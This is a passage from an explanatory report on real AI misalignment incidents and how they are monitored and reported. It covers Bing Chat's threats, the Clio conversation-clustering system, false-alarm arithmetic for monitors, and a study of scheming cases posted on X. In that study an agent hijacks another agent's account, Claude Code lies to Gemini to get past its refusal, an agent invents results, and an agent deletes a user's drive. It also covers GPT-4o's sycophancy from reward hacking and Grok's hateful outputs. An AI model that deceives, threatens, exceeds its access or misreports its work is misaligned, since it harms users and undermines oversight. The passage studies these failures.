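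Later reports confirmed part of this. In March 2023, Microsoft said that the Bing preview had run on an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks (Fortune, 2023). The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing out an unreleased version of GPT-4 without more training, and had said that reducing inaccurate or bizarre responses would take time. Branwen took all this as proof that the model had received no RLHF. But a later New Yorker article, based largely on Microsoft's account, reported that the company had used RLHF, with hundreds of workers, on its version of GPT-4, without making clear whether it did so before or after the February launch. Microsoft was using the method by early March, when Parakhin mentioned that Bing's new settings used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". The model was GPT-4 and probably had too little training before release,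 but the claim that it had received no RLHF at all remains an inference.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had compiled the best-known collection of Bing Chat's replies, raised a more worrying possibility. Failures that look goal-directed, such as threats made in self-defence, might be harder to remove from more capable models, and Microsoft had described the new model as more powerful than ChatGPT. Hubinger called this "the scary hypothesis" and did not claim to know the cause. A study of model-written evaluations by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic gave the hypothesis some support. In their tests, larger models and models with more RLHF expressed more desire for power and self-preservation when playing the part of an assistant. If that pattern applied to Bing Chat, more RLHF might not have fixed its failures.

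The confirmation that Bing ran on GPT-4 supports Hubinger's premise that the model was more capable, but it does not show that capability caused the hostility. The same Anthropic study had found that large models tend to agree with users, whereas Bing Chat was notorious for arguing with them. This objection is limited, because Bing Chat was usually cooperative at first. The experience of OpenAI's staff suggests that training could have removed the hostility. Dave Willner, then the company's head of trust and safety, recalled that after its initial training GPT-4 was "a bit of a mirror" and could encourage a user who was considering self-harm. Further training on human ratings reduced some of this behaviour.

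The complaint from India might help to explain the behaviour if it were known which model produced the rude replies of November 2022. According to Parakhin, the first version of Sydney ran on an older Microsoft model, and the team moved gradually to OpenAI's. If the older model produced the replies, then neither GPT-4 nor its size is necessary for the behaviour, and something the versions shared, perhaps Microsoft's own dialogue data, is a more likely cause. But Microsoft has said only that the Indian tests used "earlier models", and it had access to OpenAI's new model by the summer of 2022, so the replies could have come from either.

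In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about catastrophic risks from AI, thought the chatbot was mostly acting out a kind of story it had seen in training, rather than pursuing goals it had developed on its own. The transcript of Roose's conversation fits this explanation well. Machines that long to be human and fall in love are common in science fiction, and Roose's questions set up that kind of story. The chatbot produced what a plausible character would say next, whether or not it was true. When Roose asked for the names of employees who worked on the project, it offered Alice, Bob and Carol, the standard placeholder names in computer science.

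Role-play explains the content of Bing Chat's replies better than it explains how easily they appeared. ChatGPT was trained on many of the same stories, but it generally played a villain only when a user asked for one. Bing Chat took on a similar wounded, combative manner with many users, sometimes after only a disagreement about a date. Something in its training or instructions must have made that character easy to elicit. Karnofsky, who favoured Branwen's guess about training, saw no conflict between the two explanations. Together they fit the evidence best, because enough RLHF by Microsoft would probably have made the character harder to elicit.

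### What a screenshot can prove

Almost everything that outsiders knew about Bing Chat came from screenshots and transcripts. Screenshots are easy to fake, and Hubinger admitted he could not verify every example. But there is little doubt that the behaviour was real, because the examples shared odd habits of repetition that would have been hard to fake, and journalists encountered the same hostility themselves. WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* reports that the chatbot compared Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and that testers at National Public Radio also had strange experiences.

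Later reports are not fully independent of earlier ones, because Bing Chat searched the web and articles it found about Sydney could influence its answers. Branwen warned at the time that the chatbot's answers about itself after mid-February might echo what people had already published.

A screenshot also leaves out whatever came before it. In one of Hubinger's examples, the chatbot called a user a rude liar, but the user had been lying about who they were. Roose's full transcript lets readers judge how much his questions shaped the answers, which is why thezvi rated it above the Associated Press's description of its own conversation. Even a complete transcript shows only what the chatbot wrote. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed to have spied on Microsoft's developers through their webcams. Roose noted that it could not carry out the destructive acts it described.

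In the comments under Hubinger's collection, readers argued over whether the examples showed misalignment at all. One critic objected that a model can produce the words "I'm thinking about ways to kill you" without any internal process that plans a killing. Better evidence, in the critic's view, would be words that led someone to harm or that the model had chosen for that purpose. Hubinger answered that the collection used a simpler standard, which was whether the chatbot was doing what Microsoft and OpenAI presumably did not want. The critic accepted that standard but doubted that Hubinger had chosen the examples by it, because most of the chatbot's departures from its developers' wishes were probably invented facts and sources, while the collection consisted mainly of threats and insults.

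Hubinger's defenders replied that hostility to customers was more serious than a false citation, and was new compared with ChatGPT. The critic thought Microsoft had more to fear from a falsehood that someone acted on. Another reader agreed that the threats were probably empty but pointed out that nobody could reliably tell made-up talk from planning. Others said that once models were connected to tools, another program could carry out a model's written plan to hurt someone.

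One reader proposed an experiment to test whether the chatbot intended harm or only wrote threatening text. The user would tell the chatbot that seeing a certain actor's name would put them in mortal danger, and then provoke it. If it wrote the name only after the provocation, that would suggest an attempt to do harm. Someone tried this in about five conversations. In most of them the chatbot expressed annoyance and ended the conversation, but it never wrote the name. This is weak evidence, because there were few conversations and Microsoft had by then let the chatbot end them. Still, the experiment was a better test of intent than another screenshot of a threat.

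The hostility was misalignment under the definition used here, because the developers did not intend it and many of the users had not asked for it. The screenshots are enough to show this, and they also show that Microsoft's safeguards failed to block the behaviour. But people post what is striking, so neither the screenshots nor the transcripts that researchers later collected from X can show how often it happened. Microsoft had the records to work out a rate, but its published figures on approval of answers and length of conversations do not measure hostility.

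### What observers concluded

Roose had thought factual errors were the main problem with such systems, but now worried more that they would learn to influence people, sometimes towards harmful acts. Matsakis was less surprised, arguing that Microsoft should have known from Tay and Galactica that chatbots go wrong when users provoke them, and that it should have disclosed the Indian trial and what it learned there. Scott described Roose's conversation as "part of the learning process" before a wider release.

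Branwen doubted that people would learn much from such episodes. A "warning shot" is an accident serious enough to alarm people but not to cause a disaster. Because the worst did not happen, people who do not already fear the danger will see a minor bug that the developer can patch rather than a warning.

Karnofsky answered "yes and no" to the question of whether Bing Chat was an early sign of the catastrophic risks that some researchers expected from AI. On the "no" side, the chatbot was probably acting out a story, had probably had less of the training that makes a chatbot polite, and did not "even remotely" threaten a global catastrophe. More training might easily fix its behaviour. On the "yes" side, Microsoft had released a powerful system that nobody could clearly explain. A model's makers can only speculate about why it turns out polite or hostile, and Karnofsky feared that competition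 would push companies to release far more capable models while understanding them just as poorly. Karnofsky expected Bing Chat to become less strange over time, because changing an AI's behaviour is straightforward, but warned that the improvement "might even provide false reassurance".

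## 2024 to 2026: reading real conversations and collecting incident reports

Microsoft had the records to work out how often Bing Chat turned hostile, but a rare kind of conversation is hard to find among millions, far more than any team could read. Privacy also limits what a company's staff may read, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses, their debts and their employers' plans. Some of the content would also distress the staff reading it. Developers therefore use classifiers to flag conversations that resemble a known kind of harm. Like the classifiers in DeepMind's red-teaming experiment, these miss kinds of harm their designers did not define.

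*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find patterns that nobody had specified beforehand. The system uses Claude models to summarise conversations and group the summaries. Analysts then read descriptions of the groups instead of the conversations.

### How Clio works

Clio usually starts with an unfiltered sample of conversations and processes it in five steps:

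1. It extracts features, which Anthropic calls facets, from each conversation. A program counts the turns, while a small Claude model identifies the language and summarises what the user wanted.
2. It converts each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the summaries into *k* groups. It starts with *k* centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its group, and repeats until the groups settle. For a large sample, *k* can be many thousands.
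3. A larger Claude model reads some of the summaries in each group and writes a title and a short description.
4. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy. In a test on public data, it put a request for a caption about small businesses and video marketing in a group for social media captions. That group belonged to a broader one for social media content, which in turn came under digital marketing.
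5. Analysts explore the groups on a map, which they can colour by language, growth or the share of requests that Claude refused.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so a developer can afford to repeat it often.

Clio protects privacy in four ways. The model that writes the summaries has instructions to omit private details, and so does the model that describes the groups. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Finally, another model checks the descriptions and removes groups that still reveal something private. In a test on 5,000 conversations, details that could identify a person or a small organisation appeared in about 10% of the original texts, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions.

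A model judged how private each text was, so these results are not a guarantee. Clio offers no formal protection such as differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the output. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents a way to extract private information from summaries like Clio's.

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can then trace the results to individual accounts. Strong privacy and effective enforcement conflict here because the staff may be looking for only a handful of accounts, which the minimum group size would hide.

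### How accurate Clio is, and what it found

Reviewers compared 200 real conversations with Clio's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors occurred in long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some requests but usually kept the most harmful ones. They also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to groups and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there.

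To test the whole process, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio matched 94% of them to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of conversations, which covered 18 harmful subjects such as making illegal drugs. Tamkin and colleagues attribute this partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material and partly to overlap between the subjects.

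Both figures probably overstate how well Clio finds new problems. Claude wrote the conversations that Clio sorted, and real ones are messier. The researchers also gave Clio the list of subjects for the final stage of sorting, although its main purpose is to find subjects that nobody has listed. Without the list, it produced mostly sensible groups, but the researchers did not score those results.

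Anthropic then used Clio to check its existing safety classifiers. Claude rated how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each group's average rating with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Groups with high ratings but few flags revealed what the classifiers were missing:

- They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text.
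- They flagged only 31% of conversations in a group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.
- They flagged 60% of conversations in a group that asked for novels with extreme sex and violence.

The classifiers also flagged harmless material, including job applications, security-related programming questions, and combat statistics for *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters. In this comparison, the researchers treated Claude's ratings as correct. Those ratings had agreed well with human judgements in a test on 200 conversations, but the method cannot reveal harms that both Claude and the classifiers miss. A missing flag also does not prove that the user got the harmful content, because the model may have refused.

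Clio also helped staff find patterns that no single conversation would reveal. One large group contained requests from many accounts for search keywords on the same topic. No single request broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, found that the accounts were a coordinated network producing spam, and banned the network. They also found accounts reselling access to Claude. Anthropic ran Clio after it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, and before that year's US elections, because it did not expect to foresee every problem. Staff reviewed suspicious groups before acting and did not ban anyone on Clio's evidence alone.

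Almost all of these discoveries concern what users did, so they reveal more about misuse than about misalignment. A model's own faults are harder to find this way. If Clio groups conversations by what the user requested, for instance, sycophantic answers will be spread across thousands of groups, from business plans to poetry. An analyst could set Clio to summarise how the assistant treated the user instead, but would first have to suspect a problem.

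### Why most alarms about rare behaviour are false

Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is little use for finding a single case of extreme misuse. To find one, a developer needs a monitor that checks each conversation separately or, for an agent, a whole sequence of actions. Even an accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare.

Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is bad, and that a monitor catches 95% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Such a low rate is realistic, since the workarounds that Anthropic caught in Mythos 5.1 were rarer still. In a million conversations, the monitor would produce these results:

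| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are correct, or about 0.9%. More generally, let *p* be the share of conversations that are bad, *s* the share of bad ones that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless ones that it flags. The share of flags that are correct is then:

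*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Catching every bad conversation would raise the share of flagged conversations that are actually bad to only 1%, because harmless conversations are so much more common. Wrongly flagging 0.01% of harmless conversations instead of 1% would raise that share to 49%.

The number of flags is also a poor guide to whether the behaviour is becoming more common. If the number of bad conversations doubled to 200, the number of flags would rise by less than 1%, from 10,094 to 10,188. A slight change in what harmless users talk about could easily have a larger effect.

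Developers can address this by having a more capable model or a person review the flagged conversations. Suppose the reviewer confirms 80% of the bad conversations and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. Of the 10,094 flagged conversations, 76 bad ones and about 100 harmless ones remain, so 43% of the confirmed flags are correct. Careful investigation becomes practical because staff have 176 conversations to examine instead of 10,094. However, the two stages together miss 24 of the 100 bad conversations, including 5 that the first monitor didn't flag and the reviewer therefore never saw. The first stage should therefore flag even doubtful cases, so that a stricter second stage can review them.

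This calculation assumes that the reviewer can judge the flagged harmless conversations as easily as any others. In practice they are harder to judge, as with violent fiction or legitimate security work. If the reviewer wrongly confirmed 10% of them, only 7% of the confirmed flags would be correct. A second stage therefore helps most when it uses information that the first lacked, such as the account's other conversations or the results of the agent's actions.

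### Reports from outside the company

Outsiders cannot search a developer's logs, so they collect the failures that people report. Two such collections are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries. Because both rely heavily on news stories, their totals are a poor guide to how many failures occurred. For example, one entry in the OECD's monitor, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), covers a study of nearly 700 cases.

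That study came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched posts on X for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as ignoring instructions. They collected posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI, included a word related either to scheming or to shock and alarm, and contained an image or a link to a shared conversation.

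The researchers then narrowed down the posts in stages:

| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap model considered possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts with fairly strong evidence, according to Claude Opus 4.6 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The cheap model was told to keep borderline posts. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the evidence from 0 to 9, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. A score of 5 meant that misalignment or concealment was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. About 1 in 200 of the posts that passed the first screen reached this score.

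To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. Claude's agreement with their combined ratings was 0.77, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.70 between the two experts. But the researchers had chosen the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, whereas strong cases were rare among the 183,420 posts. As the calculation above shows, a judge that performs well on a balanced sample can still produce many false alarms when real cases are rare. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, a score that allowed for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. Only one scored 8, and none scored 9.

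In the incident that scored 8, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping. The agent's owner later released its system prompt, which contained no instruction to do anything like this. This case is unusually well documented because both Shambaugh and the owner published accounts. For most of the other incidents, the only evidence was a screenshot and the user's description.

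The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first screen rose only 1.7-fold, so growing discussion of the subject cannot easily explain the whole increase. But this comparison does not account for how much people were using agents, and several new agents came out during those months, including OpenClaw, a free program that lets a model act on a user's computer. If people gave agents five times as many tasks, incidents would rise fivefold even if the models behaved no worse. Users may also have become better at documenting what went wrong. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge these explanations and say their method cannot measure how likely a model is to scheme.

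Later counts suggest the increase was not steady. 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a brief second-hand summary, says the centre counted 306 incidents in July 2026, up 94% from June. That implies about 158 in June, half as many as in the month to mid-March. If these figures are right and the method stayed the same, the count is probably sensitive to new releases and to what people on X are discussing.

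Many of the incidents would have been hard to predict from tests of conversation alone. One agent lost access to the chat service Discord and took over another agent's account to keep posting. When Google's Gemini refused to give Claude Code a transcript of a video, Claude Code falsely told Gemini that the transcript was for people with hearing impairments. In another case, an agent invented results to make a fault seem fixed, and said it did so to stop the user being angry.

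The most damaging incidents are weaker evidence of misalignment. Google's coding tool Antigravity deleted the contents of a user's drive, including years of photographs, after the user asked it to clear a cache. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that in such cases the AI may have misunderstood its instructions. They found agents that lied or ignored limits, but no clear case that combined severe harm with a deliberate strategy.

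Collections like this also over-represent failed deception, because users can only post about lies they notice. The study covers only X, where programmers and AI enthusiasts are common, and companies often forbid staff to publish their conversations, so the actual number of incidents was almost certainly higher than the study's count. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is smaller and more selective. It contains 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and acted deceptively.

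Public reports can still lead to repairs. A complaint on X about an agent made by the software company Replit attracted so much attention that it changed the product. Some developers also pay outsiders to report flaws, through programs called bug bounties. These work best for flaws that the finder can reproduce reliably, such as jailbreaks. They are less suited to an agent that misbehaves once in thousands of tasks, or to flattery that harms someone over months.

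Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have also agreed to share some information with one another. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the agreement covers vulnerabilities, attacks on models and dangerous capabilities, but only where they threaten national security or public safety. It is unclear how the companies use the agreement in practice.

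### What developers must report by law

California was the first of the two US states discussed here to require reports. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, obliges developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers four situations:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (its parameters), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
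- A catastrophic risk becomes real. This means that one incident contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
- Developers or users lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
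- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended by Senate bill *S. 8828*, uses the same definition but sets a shorter deadline. In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

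Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to notify national authorities of serious incidents, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* lists the harms that the draft guidance covers: death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. A single death, rather than 50, can therefore qualify, as can an unlawful act of discrimination.

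| | California | New York | EU, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | December 2027 or August 2028 |

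The European reporting duty was to start in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025). But Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. In effect, this also delays reporting under Article 73. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, have a separate reporting duty under Article 55, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

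Most of the failures described so far would not have required a report in California or New York. Bing Chat's threats and GPT-4o's flattery do not meet any of the four descriptions. The loss of a user's photographs does not either, because property damage counts only above $1 billion. Even a death may not require a report. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention a lawsuit that links a murder-suicide to a chatbot's support for paranoid beliefs. Under SB 53, the case would count only if it amounted to a "loss of control", a term the law does not define. The EU's list of harms includes death, but Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, and a general chatbot is not automatically one.

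The provision on deceiving the developer is the closest to an early warning of misalignment, because it does not require anyone to have been hurt. But the developer is the first to judge whether the deception materially increased a catastrophic risk. An agent that lies to its user is not covered unless the incident qualifies for another reason. The developer of a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations does not have to report incidents, however capable the model is, though California encourages it to.

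A developer that monitors poorly will also have less to report, because California's deadline runs from the discovery of an incident. Large developers must publish a description of how they identify incidents, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee pointed out that SB 53 does not set particular standards for such disclosures. Both states can fine large developers up to $1 million for a first failure to report. Developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less have the same duty to report incidents but do not face these fines.

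The public will learn little from individual reports, because both states exempt them from public-records laws. Even the copies sent to California's legislators may have trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). Members of the public can submit reports through an official website, but the state has to review only those from developers. Each state will publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, and New York's a year later.

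## 2025: failures that arrived with updates to ChatGPT and Grok

Developers keep changing chatbots after release, and each change can introduce a new fault for all existing users. OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. Staff often make an update by testing many small adjustments to post-training separately, combining them into one model and then evaluating that model for release. They expected the April 2025 update to be fairly subtle, so the company did not announce it.

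### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. For the next two days, staff watched early usage, internal signals and users' feedback. By Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the flattery but did not change the model itself. On Monday 28 April they started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

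Four days is quick compared with the months that a complaint from India about Microsoft's "Sidney" went unheeded. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the fault could reach many of them before the company removed it.

### Why training produced flattery

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

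A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a business plan with a serious flaw, and the model writes two answers, one frank and one flattering. The main reward signal gives the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. Users' ratings favour the flattering answer by 0.9 to 0.4. A third signal, for a friendly tone, also favours it, by 0.9 to 0.6. The total reward is each score multiplied by its weight, added up:

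| Weights | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal 100% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Main signal 75%, user ratings 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Main signal 75%, friendly tone 25% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Main signal 50%, user ratings 25%, friendly tone 25% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

If the developer adds only one of the new signals, the frank answer still scores higher, so testing each change separately would reveal no problem. If the developer adds both, the main signal keeps only half the weight and the flattering answer scores higher. Over many prompts, even a small difference in score can change a model's general manner. The weights and the friendly-tone signal are invented for this example, and OpenAI has not published its real weights.

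A thumbs-up records how a user felt about an answer at that moment. In its first statement, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on such short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. The ratings are still useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but a user who has just been told that a bad plan is brilliant has no reason to give one.

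The update was a case of reward hacking, and the flattery it produced was misalignment, because OpenAI's own rules discouraged sycophancy.

### Why each check let the update through

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which staff run on stored prompts before release, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as models mirroring the user's mood and users coming to rely on a model emotionally, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

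The A/B test also looked good, since the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But one of its measures, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, was also the new reward signal, which had pushed the model towards flattery in training. A more sycophantic model would therefore tend to do better in the test. A larger test would have reduced random error but not this bias.

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly dealt with direct harm by a malicious user, though they also covered answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. Flattery can occur without a malicious user, in a conversation about a business plan or a quarrel with a friend. OpenAI had some tests for other misbehaviour, including invented facts and deception, but used them more to track progress than to decide whether to release a model.

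Experienced staff had also tested the model by talking to it, in sessions they informally called "vibe checks". They were not explicitly looking for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Others reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI then had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update that had done well in automated evaluations and an A/B test. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was overruling these testers on the basis of the evaluations and the A/B test.

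In this case the testers noticed something that every other check missed. It is harder to say how much weight such impressions deserve in general, because OpenAI has not reported how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. If they feel uneasy about most updates, their unease is weak evidence of a problem. The account also comes from OpenAI, which made the mistake, though it is unflattering to the company and unusually detailed.

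### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its two statements, OpenAI made a number of promises about future updates:

- It would let problems with behaviour, such as invented facts, deception, unreliability or a bad personality, block a launch even when the only evidence was indirect or qualitative and the A/B test looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process and improve its other evaluations and trials.
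- It would give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.
- It would collect feedback in a way that gave heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and let them choose among several personalities.

OpenAI's later announcements show that it kept some of these promises, at least in part. In August 2025 it reported that its next main model, GPT-5, was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, so it had begun to compare models for sycophancy. In October it added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models, which made one of the neglected research subjects part of the release process.

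The promise to block launches is the most important and the hardest to check, because the public may never hear about it if OpenAI holds back a model over its behaviour. The company's August 2025, October 2025 and May 2026 reports on how ChatGPT handles distressed users describe better models and new safeguards, but give no example of a behavioural test stopping a launch.

### Grok in May and July 2025

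OpenAI could reduce ChatGPT's flattery within hours because a system prompt is quick to change. For the same reason, xAI could easily introduce serious faults into Grok, and it did so twice in two months.

On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X began replying to unrelated posts with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim about the country's white population. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI said that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, and that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

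xAI said that whoever did this had got around its review process for prompt changes, and it promised further checks on what employees could alter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) points out. This time it published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

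The July failure lasted longer. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that prepared Grok's input. The update restored old instructions that the company had meant to retire. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. During that time, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI stopped Grok's replies on the evening of 8 July.

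xAI's engineers then looked for the cause by ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. Willison (2025) reproduces the three instructions they identified. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not to fear offending people "who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The last told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever views users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech. Like Tay in 2016, it took its manner from hostile people on a public network.

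xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", a phrase that appears in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Musk gave a different impression on the same day as the apology. In a post quoted by Maginative, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, also pointed to the model's training on unfiltered text from the internet. In Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Hall argued that the changed instructions had encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic material.

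These explanations are compatible. The ablations are good evidence that the three lines triggered the behaviour. But none of the lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so the content must have come from the model and the threads it was answering, and a model with firmer limits might have followed the same instructions without praising Hitler. The July episode is therefore some evidence of misalignment. The May episode is weaker evidence, because someone had told Grok to give a political response. Without the exact wording, outsiders cannot tell whether Grok obeyed that instruction or misapplied it when it answered a question about baseball.

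No test of the underlying model could have revealed either failure, because the instructions that caused them were not part of the model. A developer could catch such a fault by retesting the whole product after every change to the prompt or to the code that assembles it. The test inputs would have to include hostile threads like those Grok responds to on X, since instructions to match the tone of a post are harmless when the post is friendly. According to xAI, the person who made the change in May bypassed review, and someone could bypass a test in the same way.

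After the July failure, xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. Publishing prompts lets outsiders look for bad instructions, but it had not prevented that failure. It helps only if the published text matches everything the product adds to a conversation.

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

The April update changed ChatGPT's manner so widely that OpenAI noticed within days. Other harms develop over weeks or months within one person's conversations.

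On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade" in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also admitted that the classifiers it runs to block such answers sometimes failed because they underestimated how serious the content was.

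OpenAI did not explain why the training weakens. Researchers at DeepMind had found in 2022 that one offensive reply made the next more likely, and in 2023 Microsoft had shortened Bing Chat's sessions because long ones went wrong. The general problem was therefore known, but the way people used the product had changed. OpenAI wrote after the April update that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

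### The Raine case

On the day of OpenAI's admission, news appeared that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide in April 2025, were suing the company. According to Fortune's (2025) summary of their account, Raine first used ChatGPT for homework and other everyday tasks and later confided in it about his mental health. In December 2024 he told it that he was thinking of suicide. The parents allege that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not, answered questions about methods, and advised him on how to hide the marks after an attempt in March.

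According to the complaint, Raine mentioned suicide 213 times in the conversations and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. The complaint also states that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. If that number is right, monitoring detected the danger repeatedly and the failure came after detection. In its August statement, OpenAI said that a team reviews the conversations of users who plan to harm others and can involve the police in urgent cases. The company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

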